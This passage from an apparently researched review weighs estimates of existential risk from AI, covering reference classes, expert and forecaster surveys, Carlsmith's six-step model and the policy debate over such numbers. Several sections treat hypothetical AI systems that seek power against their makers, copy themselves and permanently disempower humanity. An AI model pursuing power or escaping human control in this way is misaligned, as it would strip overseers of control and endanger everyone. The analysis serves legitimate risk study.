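| By category | About 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| From the share of emerging technologies that seem threatening | About 7 | 6.33% | 11% |

Counting inventions one by one gives the lowest estimate, and grouping them into categories raises it about eightfold. For the highest estimate, Freitas-Groff worked out what share of today's emerging technologies plausibly pose an extinction risk, then used that share to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed dangerous.

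Counting categories seems better than counting individual inventions when the inventions within a category are similar. Ten models of rifle are closer to one trial than to ten, because whatever stopped the first from ending humanity probably stopped the others. But counting categories requires deciding where each one ends, much as the seismologists had to decide whether to count a decade as one trial or ten.

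The prior also has a large effect, because there are no extinctions to count. It gives an average probability of 50% before any invention is counted, which is why Freitas-Groff thinks these estimates are probably too high. The record of nine categories is too short to correct a bad prior. Even if each category had a 40% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine.

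Survivorship bias could affect the list, since nobody could have compiled one that included human extinction. If survival counts as evidence, as Thomas argues, the estimate needs no correction. As with nuclear war, smaller disasters provide a check that doesn't depend on that argument. Steinhardt finds that no technology has caused an event that killed 1% of humanity within a decade. This finding is reassuring about inventions in general, but it depends on attributing deaths in modern wars to the wars rather than the weapons.

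Hindsight also biases the estimate. Once an invention has turned out to be harmless, it is hard to imagine having feared it, so an analyst may leave it off the list. This makes the list too short and the estimated risk too high.

### Whether failed predictions of doom are reassuring

Some sceptics use past predictions of disaster, rather than past inventions, as the reference class. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier fears that industrial technology would destroy civilisation through nuclear war, pollution and resource depletion, overpopulation, or global warming. Civilisation has survived, and the magazine presents AI as the latest of these fears.

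Four failed predictions are weak evidence that the fifth will fail. The chance that it comes true would be 10% with the Jeffreys prior and 17% with Laplace's rule. Getting below 1% would take about 50 failed predictions with the Jeffreys prior or 100 with Laplace's rule. Religious prophecies could easily supply that many, but their failure has little bearing on an argument about machines. Catastrophes from nuclear war and global warming also remain possible, so it is too early to count those predictions as failures.

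A bigger problem is that such lists include only failed predictions, so their success rate is zero by construction. In a 2005 mailing-list discussion, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant suggested a fairer test, collecting every prediction of a supposedly unprecedented event and counting how often the event happened. Another objected that forecasters can't invent a reference class when none is obvious and call the result an outside view. The proposed count would include the successes, but it would still combine predictions made for very different reasons.

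The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* responds to Ryan Briggs's observation that predictions of the world's end or total upheaval have always failed. It applies the anthropic shadow to forecasters, arguing that people can only ever observe failed predictions because a successful one would leave nobody to notice. Doomsday preachers might therefore be good forecasters despite their record.

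One reader replied with a coin-tossing example much like Thomas's, and the post's author answered that people can't observe their own extinction. The reader seems to be right that past survival is some evidence that past dangers were small, because, as in the fishing net example, being unable to observe the other outcome doesn't change how strong the evidence is.

That conclusion is of limited help to the sceptics, because evidence about past dangers applies to AGI only if AGI resembles them. Another reader doubted that the shadow mattered much for asteroids or volcanoes, since there have been few near misses for total extinction. Briggs replied that his main point had been the close resemblance between claims about AI risk and messianic prophecy. The resemblance might explain why some people find the claims appealing, but it isn't evidence about what an AGI would do. Frequent false warnings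 make a new warning a poor guide to whether a catastrophe is coming, but they don't make the catastrophe any less likely.

### Disasters that killed at least 1% of humanity

Steinhardt avoids the problem of zero events by counting past catastrophes. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. Eleven events since 1500, all of them wars, famines or epidemics, each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% per year.

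For larger disasters, he fitted a curve in which an event's frequency is inversely proportional to the share of people it kills. An event that kills 10% of humanity is then a tenth as frequent as one that kills 1%, so its rate is 0.2% per year, or about 5% over 25 years.

The curve can't safely be extended to extinction. For a disaster that kills everyone, it would give a probability of 0.02% per year, or 1 in 5,000. That is almost three times the strict limit on natural extinction risk, 1 in 14,000 per year, derived from humanity's 200,000 years of survival. The two figures cover different causes, but the comparison suggests that disasters become rarer much faster than the curve implies as they approach extinction. This may be because the last survivors of a war or famine are easier to feed and harder to find.

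The record is also incomplete. The number of catastrophes appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made less common. Steinhardt suspects that people recorded a larger share of the later ones. Since the 1950s, the world has been unusually calm. Nine large famines occurred in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second, and the number of major wars fell from five to one. An analyst who started the record in 1950 would estimate a much lower rate.

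Steinhardt studies past catastrophes for their causes as well as their rates. Human catastrophes and species extinctions both tend to involve large natural events, organisms that copy themselves and spread among unprepared victims, or coordinated groups of people seeking land and power. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt to new data and coordinate, so he considers AI more dangerous than a typical invention. Looking for causes seems more useful than counting cases because it gives researchers properties to look for in an AI system, though it doesn't show how much each one adds to the risk.

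### Incidents involving existing AI

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI systems, and its records go back to 1982. When Freitas-Groff examined it, AI systems had killed people in at most a few dozen incidents, and in fewer than ten on the most reasonable count.

To estimate the chance of eight billion deaths, Freitas-Groff fitted curves to these small death tolls and extended them. Normal and lognormal curves, in which huge disasters are extremely rare, gave an annual probability of zero. A Pareto curve, which allows for occasional enormous disasters, gave an annual probability of up to 0.01%, or 0.52% over fifty years. (The document lists 0.104% as the fifty-year maximum, but that is the figure for ten years.) None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. The method also produced a higher risk for one year than for the whole history of AI companies since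 1982. Freitas-Groff attributes this absurd result to the poor fit and regards this reference class as uninformative about extinction.

Which companies to count is just as uncertain. About 11% of major AI companies had reported a critical incident, but only 0.03% of all AI companies had. The definition of "critical" includes near misses, in which many people were almost killed, and outcomes far short of extinction, such as serious disruption at a national scale.

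An AI incident database contains only incidents that left a trace somebody noticed. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian leaves a wreck and a police report, but an applicant whose loan a program wrongly rejects may never learn that software made the decision. Companies can keep internal failures quiet, as governments do with nuclear incidents. Conversely, growing public interest in AI can raise the number of reports even if systems are no more dangerous.

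Missing records of small incidents can make a huge disaster seem more likely than it is. Suppose that 100 incidents kill at least one person, ten kill at least ten, and one kills at least 100. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes an incident ten times rarer. If the database misses two-thirds of the incidents with fewer than ten deaths, it will contain 40 fatal incidents, ten of which killed at least ten people. An analyst comparing those two numbers would conclude that a tenfold increase in deaths makes an incident only four times rarer. Extending that pattern to eight billion deaths would overstate the frequency of such a disaster by a factor of about 3,500.

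### Defective products, states and companies

An AGI that went wrong could also be seen as a product with a dangerous defect. Manufacturers have recalled 58.5% of American car models within 50 years of production, and 8.2% for a defect that could kill someone. About 1.35% of new drugs left the market for safety reasons. The lowest figure is the chance that a defect in a meat product kills someone, which is about 1 in 5 billion.

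These figures differ so much because they measure different outcomes. A car recall is far less severe than human extinction, and even the lowest figures cover only the death of a single customer. Recalls also become more common when regulators take safety more seriously, so a high rate may be a good sign. Freitas-Groff gives the class little weight, but still more than it deserves. The class might help estimate how often developers release an AI system with a serious fault, but a forecaster would then need a separate estimate of how often such a fault leads to extinction.

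States and companies are the only existing agents that are arguably more intelligent than individual humans, because they combine the work of many minds. Freitas-Groff uses them to estimate how much of the world's resources an AGI might control. Government spending equals about 44% of the American economy, companies hold 54 to 63% of global assets, and 99.9% of people are citizens of some state. Freitas-Groff halves these shares for the fifty-year estimate because an AGI might gain power slowly.

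The comparison is weak because states and companies consist of people, who often hand over resources willingly and can benefit from doing so. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of minority languages as a measure of extinction but rejected it because speakers usually join another culture instead of dying out.

Combining this class with similar figures for species, inventions and automation gives a prior of 5 to 60% for AGI control over human resources, with averages of 16 to 26%. These estimates are much higher than the extinction figures, a gap that surprised Freitas-Groff. But they mix shares, such as the share of land that humans use, with probabilities, such as the chance that a major invention transforms the world. The two aren't interchangeable, since a 20% share of the economy doesn't imply a 20% chance of losing control of it. AI systems could also manage many resources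 on behalf of people, so the result is not a probability of existential catastrophe.

### What drives the spread

The choice of average accounts for much of the disagreement between the summary figures. For example, three of the species estimates are 50% for humans, 6.25% for a typical great ape and 0.11% for a typical primate. Their arithmetic mean is 19%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 4%.

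Across all the extinction classes, Freitas-Groff's weighted arithmetic mean is 3.75%, more than a hundred times the geometric mean of 0.032%. Weighting the five classes equally would make less difference, giving an arithmetic mean of about 2.6% and a geometric mean of about 0.09%.

The arithmetic mean seems more suitable than the geometric mean for combining these estimates, because the reference classes are rival ideas about what AGI resembles. If there is a one-in-three chance that the 50% estimate is the right one, it contributes 17 percentage points to the average, however low the other two are. This assumes that the weights express how likely each class is to be the right one, and Freitas-Groff chose them by intuition. The geometric mean would be reasonable if the estimates were rough measurements of the same quantity, because one wild result couldn't dominate it.

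### Reference class tennis

Critics call this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that supports its own view. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) gives an example. One side says there have been about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture and none killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0%. The other says human ancestors produced a more intelligent successor species about a dozen times and the successor always wiped out its predecessor, so the base rate is about 100%. With the Jeffreys prior, these estimates become 0.5% and 96%.

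The second class is weaker than it sounds. An ancestral species can disappear by evolving into its successor rather than being killed off, and the causes of most early human extinctions are uncertain. But Alexander's point still holds, because neither number is meaningful until an analyst has argued about the classes.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), describes an earlier dispute over which reference class to use. One commentator classed the idea of rapidly self-improving AI with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly always been wrong. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and predicted that the next economy would double in size every week or two. Yudkowsky suggested the origin of life and the beginning of human design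 as better comparisons. Judged by those, almost any prediction based on past trends would look too cautious.

Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works when the next case closely resembles past ones. Students who finished their last three essays a day before the deadline will probably finish the next one a day before it too, whatever they say they plan. But the origin of life, farming and self-improving AI differ from each other far more than a student's essays do. Yudkowsky would prefer to reason about causes and make vaguer predictions, and he objects most strongly to using a base rate to end a discussion.

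Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent years discussing the details and had never tried to end the conversation. He saw the inside and outside views as lying on a continuum, and thought it mattered most how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. "Farming" has a track record as a concept in economic history, while "self-improvement" may not. Yudkowsky suggested listing the events behind each label and asking how much they imply without it, which is good advice for either side. For example, the claim that a dominant species wipes out half of its neighbours is less impressive when restated as many large mammals dying out over 36,000 years while humans were spreading and the climate was changing.

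Freitas-Groff answers that a reference class should be a starting point for discussion. He adds that some classes are more plausible than others, that the range of frequencies may still be informative, and that the exercise shows which comparison a forecaster needs to support a very high or low estimate. The last answer is the strongest. Only two of his classes, the megafauna and the car recalls, give a probability above 50%, and the recalls don't measure extinction. Anyone who starts from such a high figure should therefore be able to explain why people resemble the megafauna, or give other reasons for it.

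The claim about the range is weaker because the list isn't a random sample of possible classes. Including ten more ways to divide the human figures would change the distribution without adding evidence about AGI.

Outside-view forecasting also has less support when applied to an AI catastrophe than its reputation suggests. A comment on *outside view as the main debiasing technique* points out that forecasters need an inside view to decide which class an event belongs to. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo complains that people give much looser methods the credibility of reference class forecasting. Good forecasters often start from a base rate, but nobody has a record of successful forecasts about events like the arrival of AGI.

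### Attempts since 2025

Recent work has mostly tried to supplement reference classes rather than find a better one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that most research on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, so it is hard to use for setting risk thresholds or choosing between policies. Researchers disagree about both how to structure the scenarios and what numbers to put into them.

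*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses historical comparisons but doesn't count them. It maps the steps by which each type of risk could lead to harm, then describes a similar historical event and discusses how the two differ. One precedent doesn't provide a base rate, but mapping the steps makes a poor match easier to spot. If a past disaster depended on a step that an AI system couldn't take, a reader can see that the comparison fails there.

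*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of AI disasters, including what might prevent them or limit the damage. Insurance underwriters would then assign each scenario a probability and a cost, and decision-makers would combine the results. The two groups would work independently, so that the people who invent a scenario don't also decide how likely it is.

Unlike Freitas-Groff's list, the proposal addresses the possibility that some disasters resemble nothing analysts have thought to count. It would also force underwriters to state a probability that others could challenge for a specific chain of events. But underwriters normally price a risk from records of past losses. For an AI disaster with no such records, they would have to use records of other events or rely on judgement, so their estimates could differ as widely as those from the six reference classes.

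## Estimates of AI risk from surveys, tournaments and step-by-step models

When no reference class resembles an AI catastrophe closely enough, analysts can ask people for a probability, or break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Both methods rely on judgement instead of counts of past events. Published estimates range from far below 1% to above 70%, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because researchers have asked different people different questions.

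### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In the best-known survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

The mean is three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce the same two figures. The median describes a typical researcher, while someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should adopt the mean as their own estimate. A news report can truthfully cite either number. Grace and colleagues also report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least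 a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

These answers are now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that, in a newer survey about policy, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That preference can't be converted into a probability, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might think that is ample reason to slow down, while one who puts it at 10% might oppose a pause because they expect it to fail.

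In September 2026, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This is a stronger claim than the same number in the 2023 survey, because the survey's question also covered disempowerment.

### Who replies

About 85% of the researchers contacted for the 2023 survey didn't reply. If they had all thought the risk was zero, the median for the whole profession would have been zero, whatever the other 15% answered. The survey's value therefore depends on whether the people who replied held similar views to those who didn't.

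Katja Grace, who led the survey, defends its sample in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been activists. Women and people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply, but those who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk than average, so their lower response rate reduced the survey's overall estimate.

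The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little". This is Grace's best evidence, because worried researchers rushing to take part can't explain that figure. But the same result weakens the survey as a forecast, since people who have barely considered a question have no special knowledge of the answer. The survey is much better evidence that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers than that the probability of extinction is 5%.

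### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the extinction question. Limiting it to the next 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean only slightly, to 14.4% according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. A version about extinction caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI had a median of 10%. This is inconsistent, because extinction from one AI-related cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

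A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the answers as "a very different story" from the usual one of experts preoccupied with existential threats. In the same survey, according to Tech Brew (2025), 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks and 9% said the reverse.

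These results don't contradict the 2023 survey, because someone can worry more about other risks from AI, or expect it to do more good than harm, and still put the chance of extinction at 5%. The London survey shows which risks come to mind first, which matters to critics who want more attention for present harms. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their complaint that speculative scenarios distract people from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. However, the London survey has a weaker sample, because only 4% of the people it contacted replied.

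Most versions of the question also leave out what people will do about the danger. A researcher might answer 1% because they expect governments to impose strict controls. If a government then cited the 1% to justify not imposing controls, it would remove the basis for the low estimate.

### An audience at Harvard

The effects of selection and wording are easiest to see in a small study from March 2026. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker was Soares, who runs an AI safety organisation. About 180 people came, and the 89 who completed both questionnaires gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the talk and 56.9% afterwards.

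The first figure is three times the mean in the 2023 survey, although the question was nearly the same. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to be worried already, and Kestin and Soares also added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

They also replaced the blank space for a number with seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", with 40% to 60% in the middle, and used the midpoint of each range to calculate the mean. Random picks would average 50%, and 57% of them would be 40% or more. Before the talk, the audience averaged 50.5%, and 57% chose 40% or more. This doesn't show that they were guessing, but a scale like this pulls uncertain people towards 50%, while a blank space lets them write 0.1%.

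The change during the event is more informative, because the same people answered the same question twice. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Among people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% gave a higher answer and nobody gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered theirs. An hour of argument can raise newcomers' estimates considerably. Some may have learned something, and others may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, a possibility that Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

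### Agreement between 241 language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give far more similar answers to this question than people do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey.

| | Language models | AI researchers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
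| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Part of the contrast arises because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, whereas each researcher answered once. Based on the reported variation between runs, single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers' figure.

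If the 241 models were independent judges, their agreement would be impressive. Averaging cancels out independent errors, so the uncertainty in their mean would be only about 0.3 percentage points. But errors that the judges share don't cancel out. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, then *n* judges provide only as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models would be worth about two independent judges.

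The models' errors are probably strongly correlated, because developers train them on much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably an average of what people have written, modified by the developers' later training. Citing the 10% as support for the human surveys may therefore count the same opinions twice.

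Two findings are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same best estimate but allowed for a higher risk. Kauk suggests that capable models might have some information about their own abilities, but they might equally have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

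Human experts share errors too, because they read the same papers and talk to each other. If the errors of any two researchers had a correlation of just 0.1, averaging the estimates of all 2,778 researchers would reduce error about as much as averaging ten independent estimates.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on the first reactions that surveys collect by having people defend their estimates. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The tournament lasted for months, and the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

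Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in 2100, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. The idea is that thinking harder brings people closer to the truth, so the best way to predict what other careful people will say is to work out what is true.

For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the two groups gave these answers.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
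|---|---|---|
| Upper quartile | 12% | 1% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Lower quartile | 0.25% | Close to 0% |

The experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which is much narrower than the survey's "extinction or disempowerment", so the experts, at 3%, weren't necessarily more optimistic than the survey respondents, at 5%.

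Months of argument barely reduced the gap. The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Selection may explain part of the initial gap, since 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a major threat to humanity. But it doesn't explain why both sides largely kept their views after hearing each other's best arguments.

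The institute then ran a smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best candidates they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would come. When asked about severe harm to humanity from AI within a thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

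By 2025 enough of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved for the institute to score them. Overall, the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, but both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

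That result favours the experts' view of AI progress by almost four to one. Someone who had considered the two groups equally credible on the subject should now have about 79% confidence in the experts. The result is weaker evidence about extinction, because AI could advance quickly and still be under control. The institute found no relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how dangerous they expected the century to be. But the scores do weaken the usual reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is that trained forecasters tend to outperform specialists.

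### Carlsmith's six steps

Breaking an estimate into steps can show where two people disagree, which a single probability of extinction doesn't. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that can make plans, understand the world well enough to carry them out, and outperform people at important tasks such as science, business or hacking.

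| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
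| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying all six probabilities gives the total, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Doubling the third probability from 40% to 80% would alone produce that change.

Small changes to several premises have a similar effect. Raising every probability by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, would bring the overall estimate to 12.7%, and lowering every one by ten points would bring it to 1.6%. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for the fifth premise, so the method leaves the answer uncertain by a factor of roughly ten or more.

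Reviewers who used the same six steps reached totals that varied far more. The philosopher David Thorstad estimated 0.00002%, and Soares more than 77%. The model showed which steps they disagreed about, though it didn't bring their estimates closer together.

One objection is that the chain covers only systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. It leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to design a pathogen, or a war between states competing to build AI. If those routes had an independent 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the total would rise from 5.1% to 8.0%. The 5.1% is therefore an estimate for one kind of AI catastrophe, and an analyst should expect it to be lower than a survey answer about all kinds.

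Dependence between the steps can cause a much larger error. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and we don't know whether AI is easy or hard to control. Each step has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. If both cases are equally likely, each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.1⁶, or 27%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second is 82% rather than 50%.

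Carlsmith avoids this error in principle, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. But people find it hard to reason this way. To estimate the probability of the fifth step, they have to imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and revise their beliefs about AI accordingly. If they instead rely on how they feel about AI today, they will tend to underestimate the probabilities of the later steps.

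The format can also push estimates up, because people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes below 10% for any step can't reach a total under one in a thousand with three steps, or under one in a million with six. The number of steps, which the modeller chooses, therefore also affects the answer.

### Which premises divide people

Public debate shows a pattern similar to the one among Carlsmith's small group of reviewers. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each argument into premises and compare optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. They then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

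| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Speakers rarely disagreed about whether extinction would be bad, and they disagreed about the current state of AI only half as often as expected. Most disputes were about what AI will do and why. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defensive systems to improve with it, so that people can correct each failure. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, replies that people would have no second chance after an existential catastrophe. In Carlsmith's terms, they disagree mainly about the fourth and fifth premises.

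The main optimistic arguments rest on the idea that people design AI and so can design it without harmful drives, while the pessimistic ones rest on the idea that AI emerges from training with goals its makers didn't choose. This dispute concerns the third premise, the one that could double Carlsmith's total by itself.

Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and they may not state their real reasons. But the finding fits the Forecasting Research Institute's project, in which opponents spent months together and also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues are hopeful that research can narrow such disagreements. That is more plausible for disagreements about the speed of AI progress, which people can observe as it happens, than for those about whether humanity could recover from a failure that has never occurred.

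### Allowing for a flawed argument

Every estimate based on a model also depends on whether the model is right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to include that doubt in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. Suppose also that their argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious error, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it did. The formula gives

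10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would reduce the total by only 0.1%. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions would reduce it far more. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only once in a million cases, and the total would fall to about two in a billion. This is why Tegmark and Bostrom's limit on the risk from particle colliders, which uses the Earth's age, is valuable alongside the older argument from cosmic rays.

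Correcting for the chance that a model is wrong raises very small estimates but can move a larger one either way. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's chain of steps misdescribes the problem. His original estimate of 5.1% falls to 3.9% if the risk in that case is 1%, and rises to 9.6% if it is 20%.

The method's weakness is that someone has to guess P(*X*|not *A*), the risk if the argument fails. For the physics experiment, even a rough guess is useful, because it shows that nobody should trust a one-in-a-billion figure from a single argument. For AI, making that guess is as hard as answering the original question.

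### The case against using these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works for AI. They reject the first, induction from past cases, because AI has no suitable reference class.

The second is deduction from a reliable theory. Sherlock Holmes works out that a suspect is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, and from this he puts the chance of catching the man at exactly two-thirds. Scientists can do something similar for asteroids by combining records of small impacts with the physics of large ones. For AI, they would need a theory of technological progress, politics and the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet. Carlsmith's chain has the form of a deduction, but its inputs are judgements.

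That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a feeling dressed up as a number. They read the explanations from participants in the persuasion tournament and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

A good track record could justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain how they reached a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and that ordinary scores can't detect people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that showing which is better with a common scoring rule would take about a hundred million forecasts.

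This second reply is too pessimistic. Its figure assumes that the two people forecast different events and that most of those events aren't rare. If both forecast the same 1,000 events, all with true probabilities below 1%, the second person would expect ten to happen and only about five would, which is usually enough to show the difference. If a forecaster gives 1% to one-in-a-million events, about 300 such forecasts with no event are enough to show that 1% is too high, by the rule of three. So researchers can test whether people exaggerate rare risks in general. The first reply still holds, because they can't test whether the same people exaggerate the risk from AI.

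Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to an event that happens, which encourages forecasters to report the upper end of their range. The scoring argument is weaker than it sounds, because a forecaster who gives equal weight to 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%, which is also the right probability to act on.

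Their conclusion is mainly political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and a number that nobody can explain isn't one. They add that officials misread such numbers. Lina Khan, for example, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

### Deciding without a reliable number

Grace replies in the AI Impacts document that guessing is unavoidable. A government that chooses between regulating a technology and rushing it is guessing how much harm and benefit will follow, even if nobody writes down the odds. She accepts that researchers' estimates are rough, but thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones.

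A wide range of estimates can still settle some decisions. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and a safety measure would reduce its probability by a tenth. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above the level in the second column.

| Cost of the measure | Probability at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.01% |
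| $100 billion | 1% |
| $1 trillion | 10% |

The first measure is worthwhile at either the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%, so a government can adopt it without deciding which group is right. The second is worthwhile only if the experts are closer to the truth, and the third only at an estimate like the 2023 survey's mean of 16.2%. Placing a higher value on human survival would lower all three thresholds.

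Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of possible risks, including a negligible one. But they also say governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and that advice also depends on a probability. A government that rejects the $1 billion measure as poor value is acting as if the risk were below 0.01%, which is a more confident forecast than most superforecasters made.

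Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable way to protect people's freedom, but companies that build a dangerous system also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point is that restrictions might increase the danger. The calculation above assumes that each measure reduces the risk by a tenth, and none of these surveys included a question about the effect of such measures. Even a 50% chance of catastrophe would not justify a measure that made catastrophe more likely.

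## Comparing sudden technological risks with slow environmental ones

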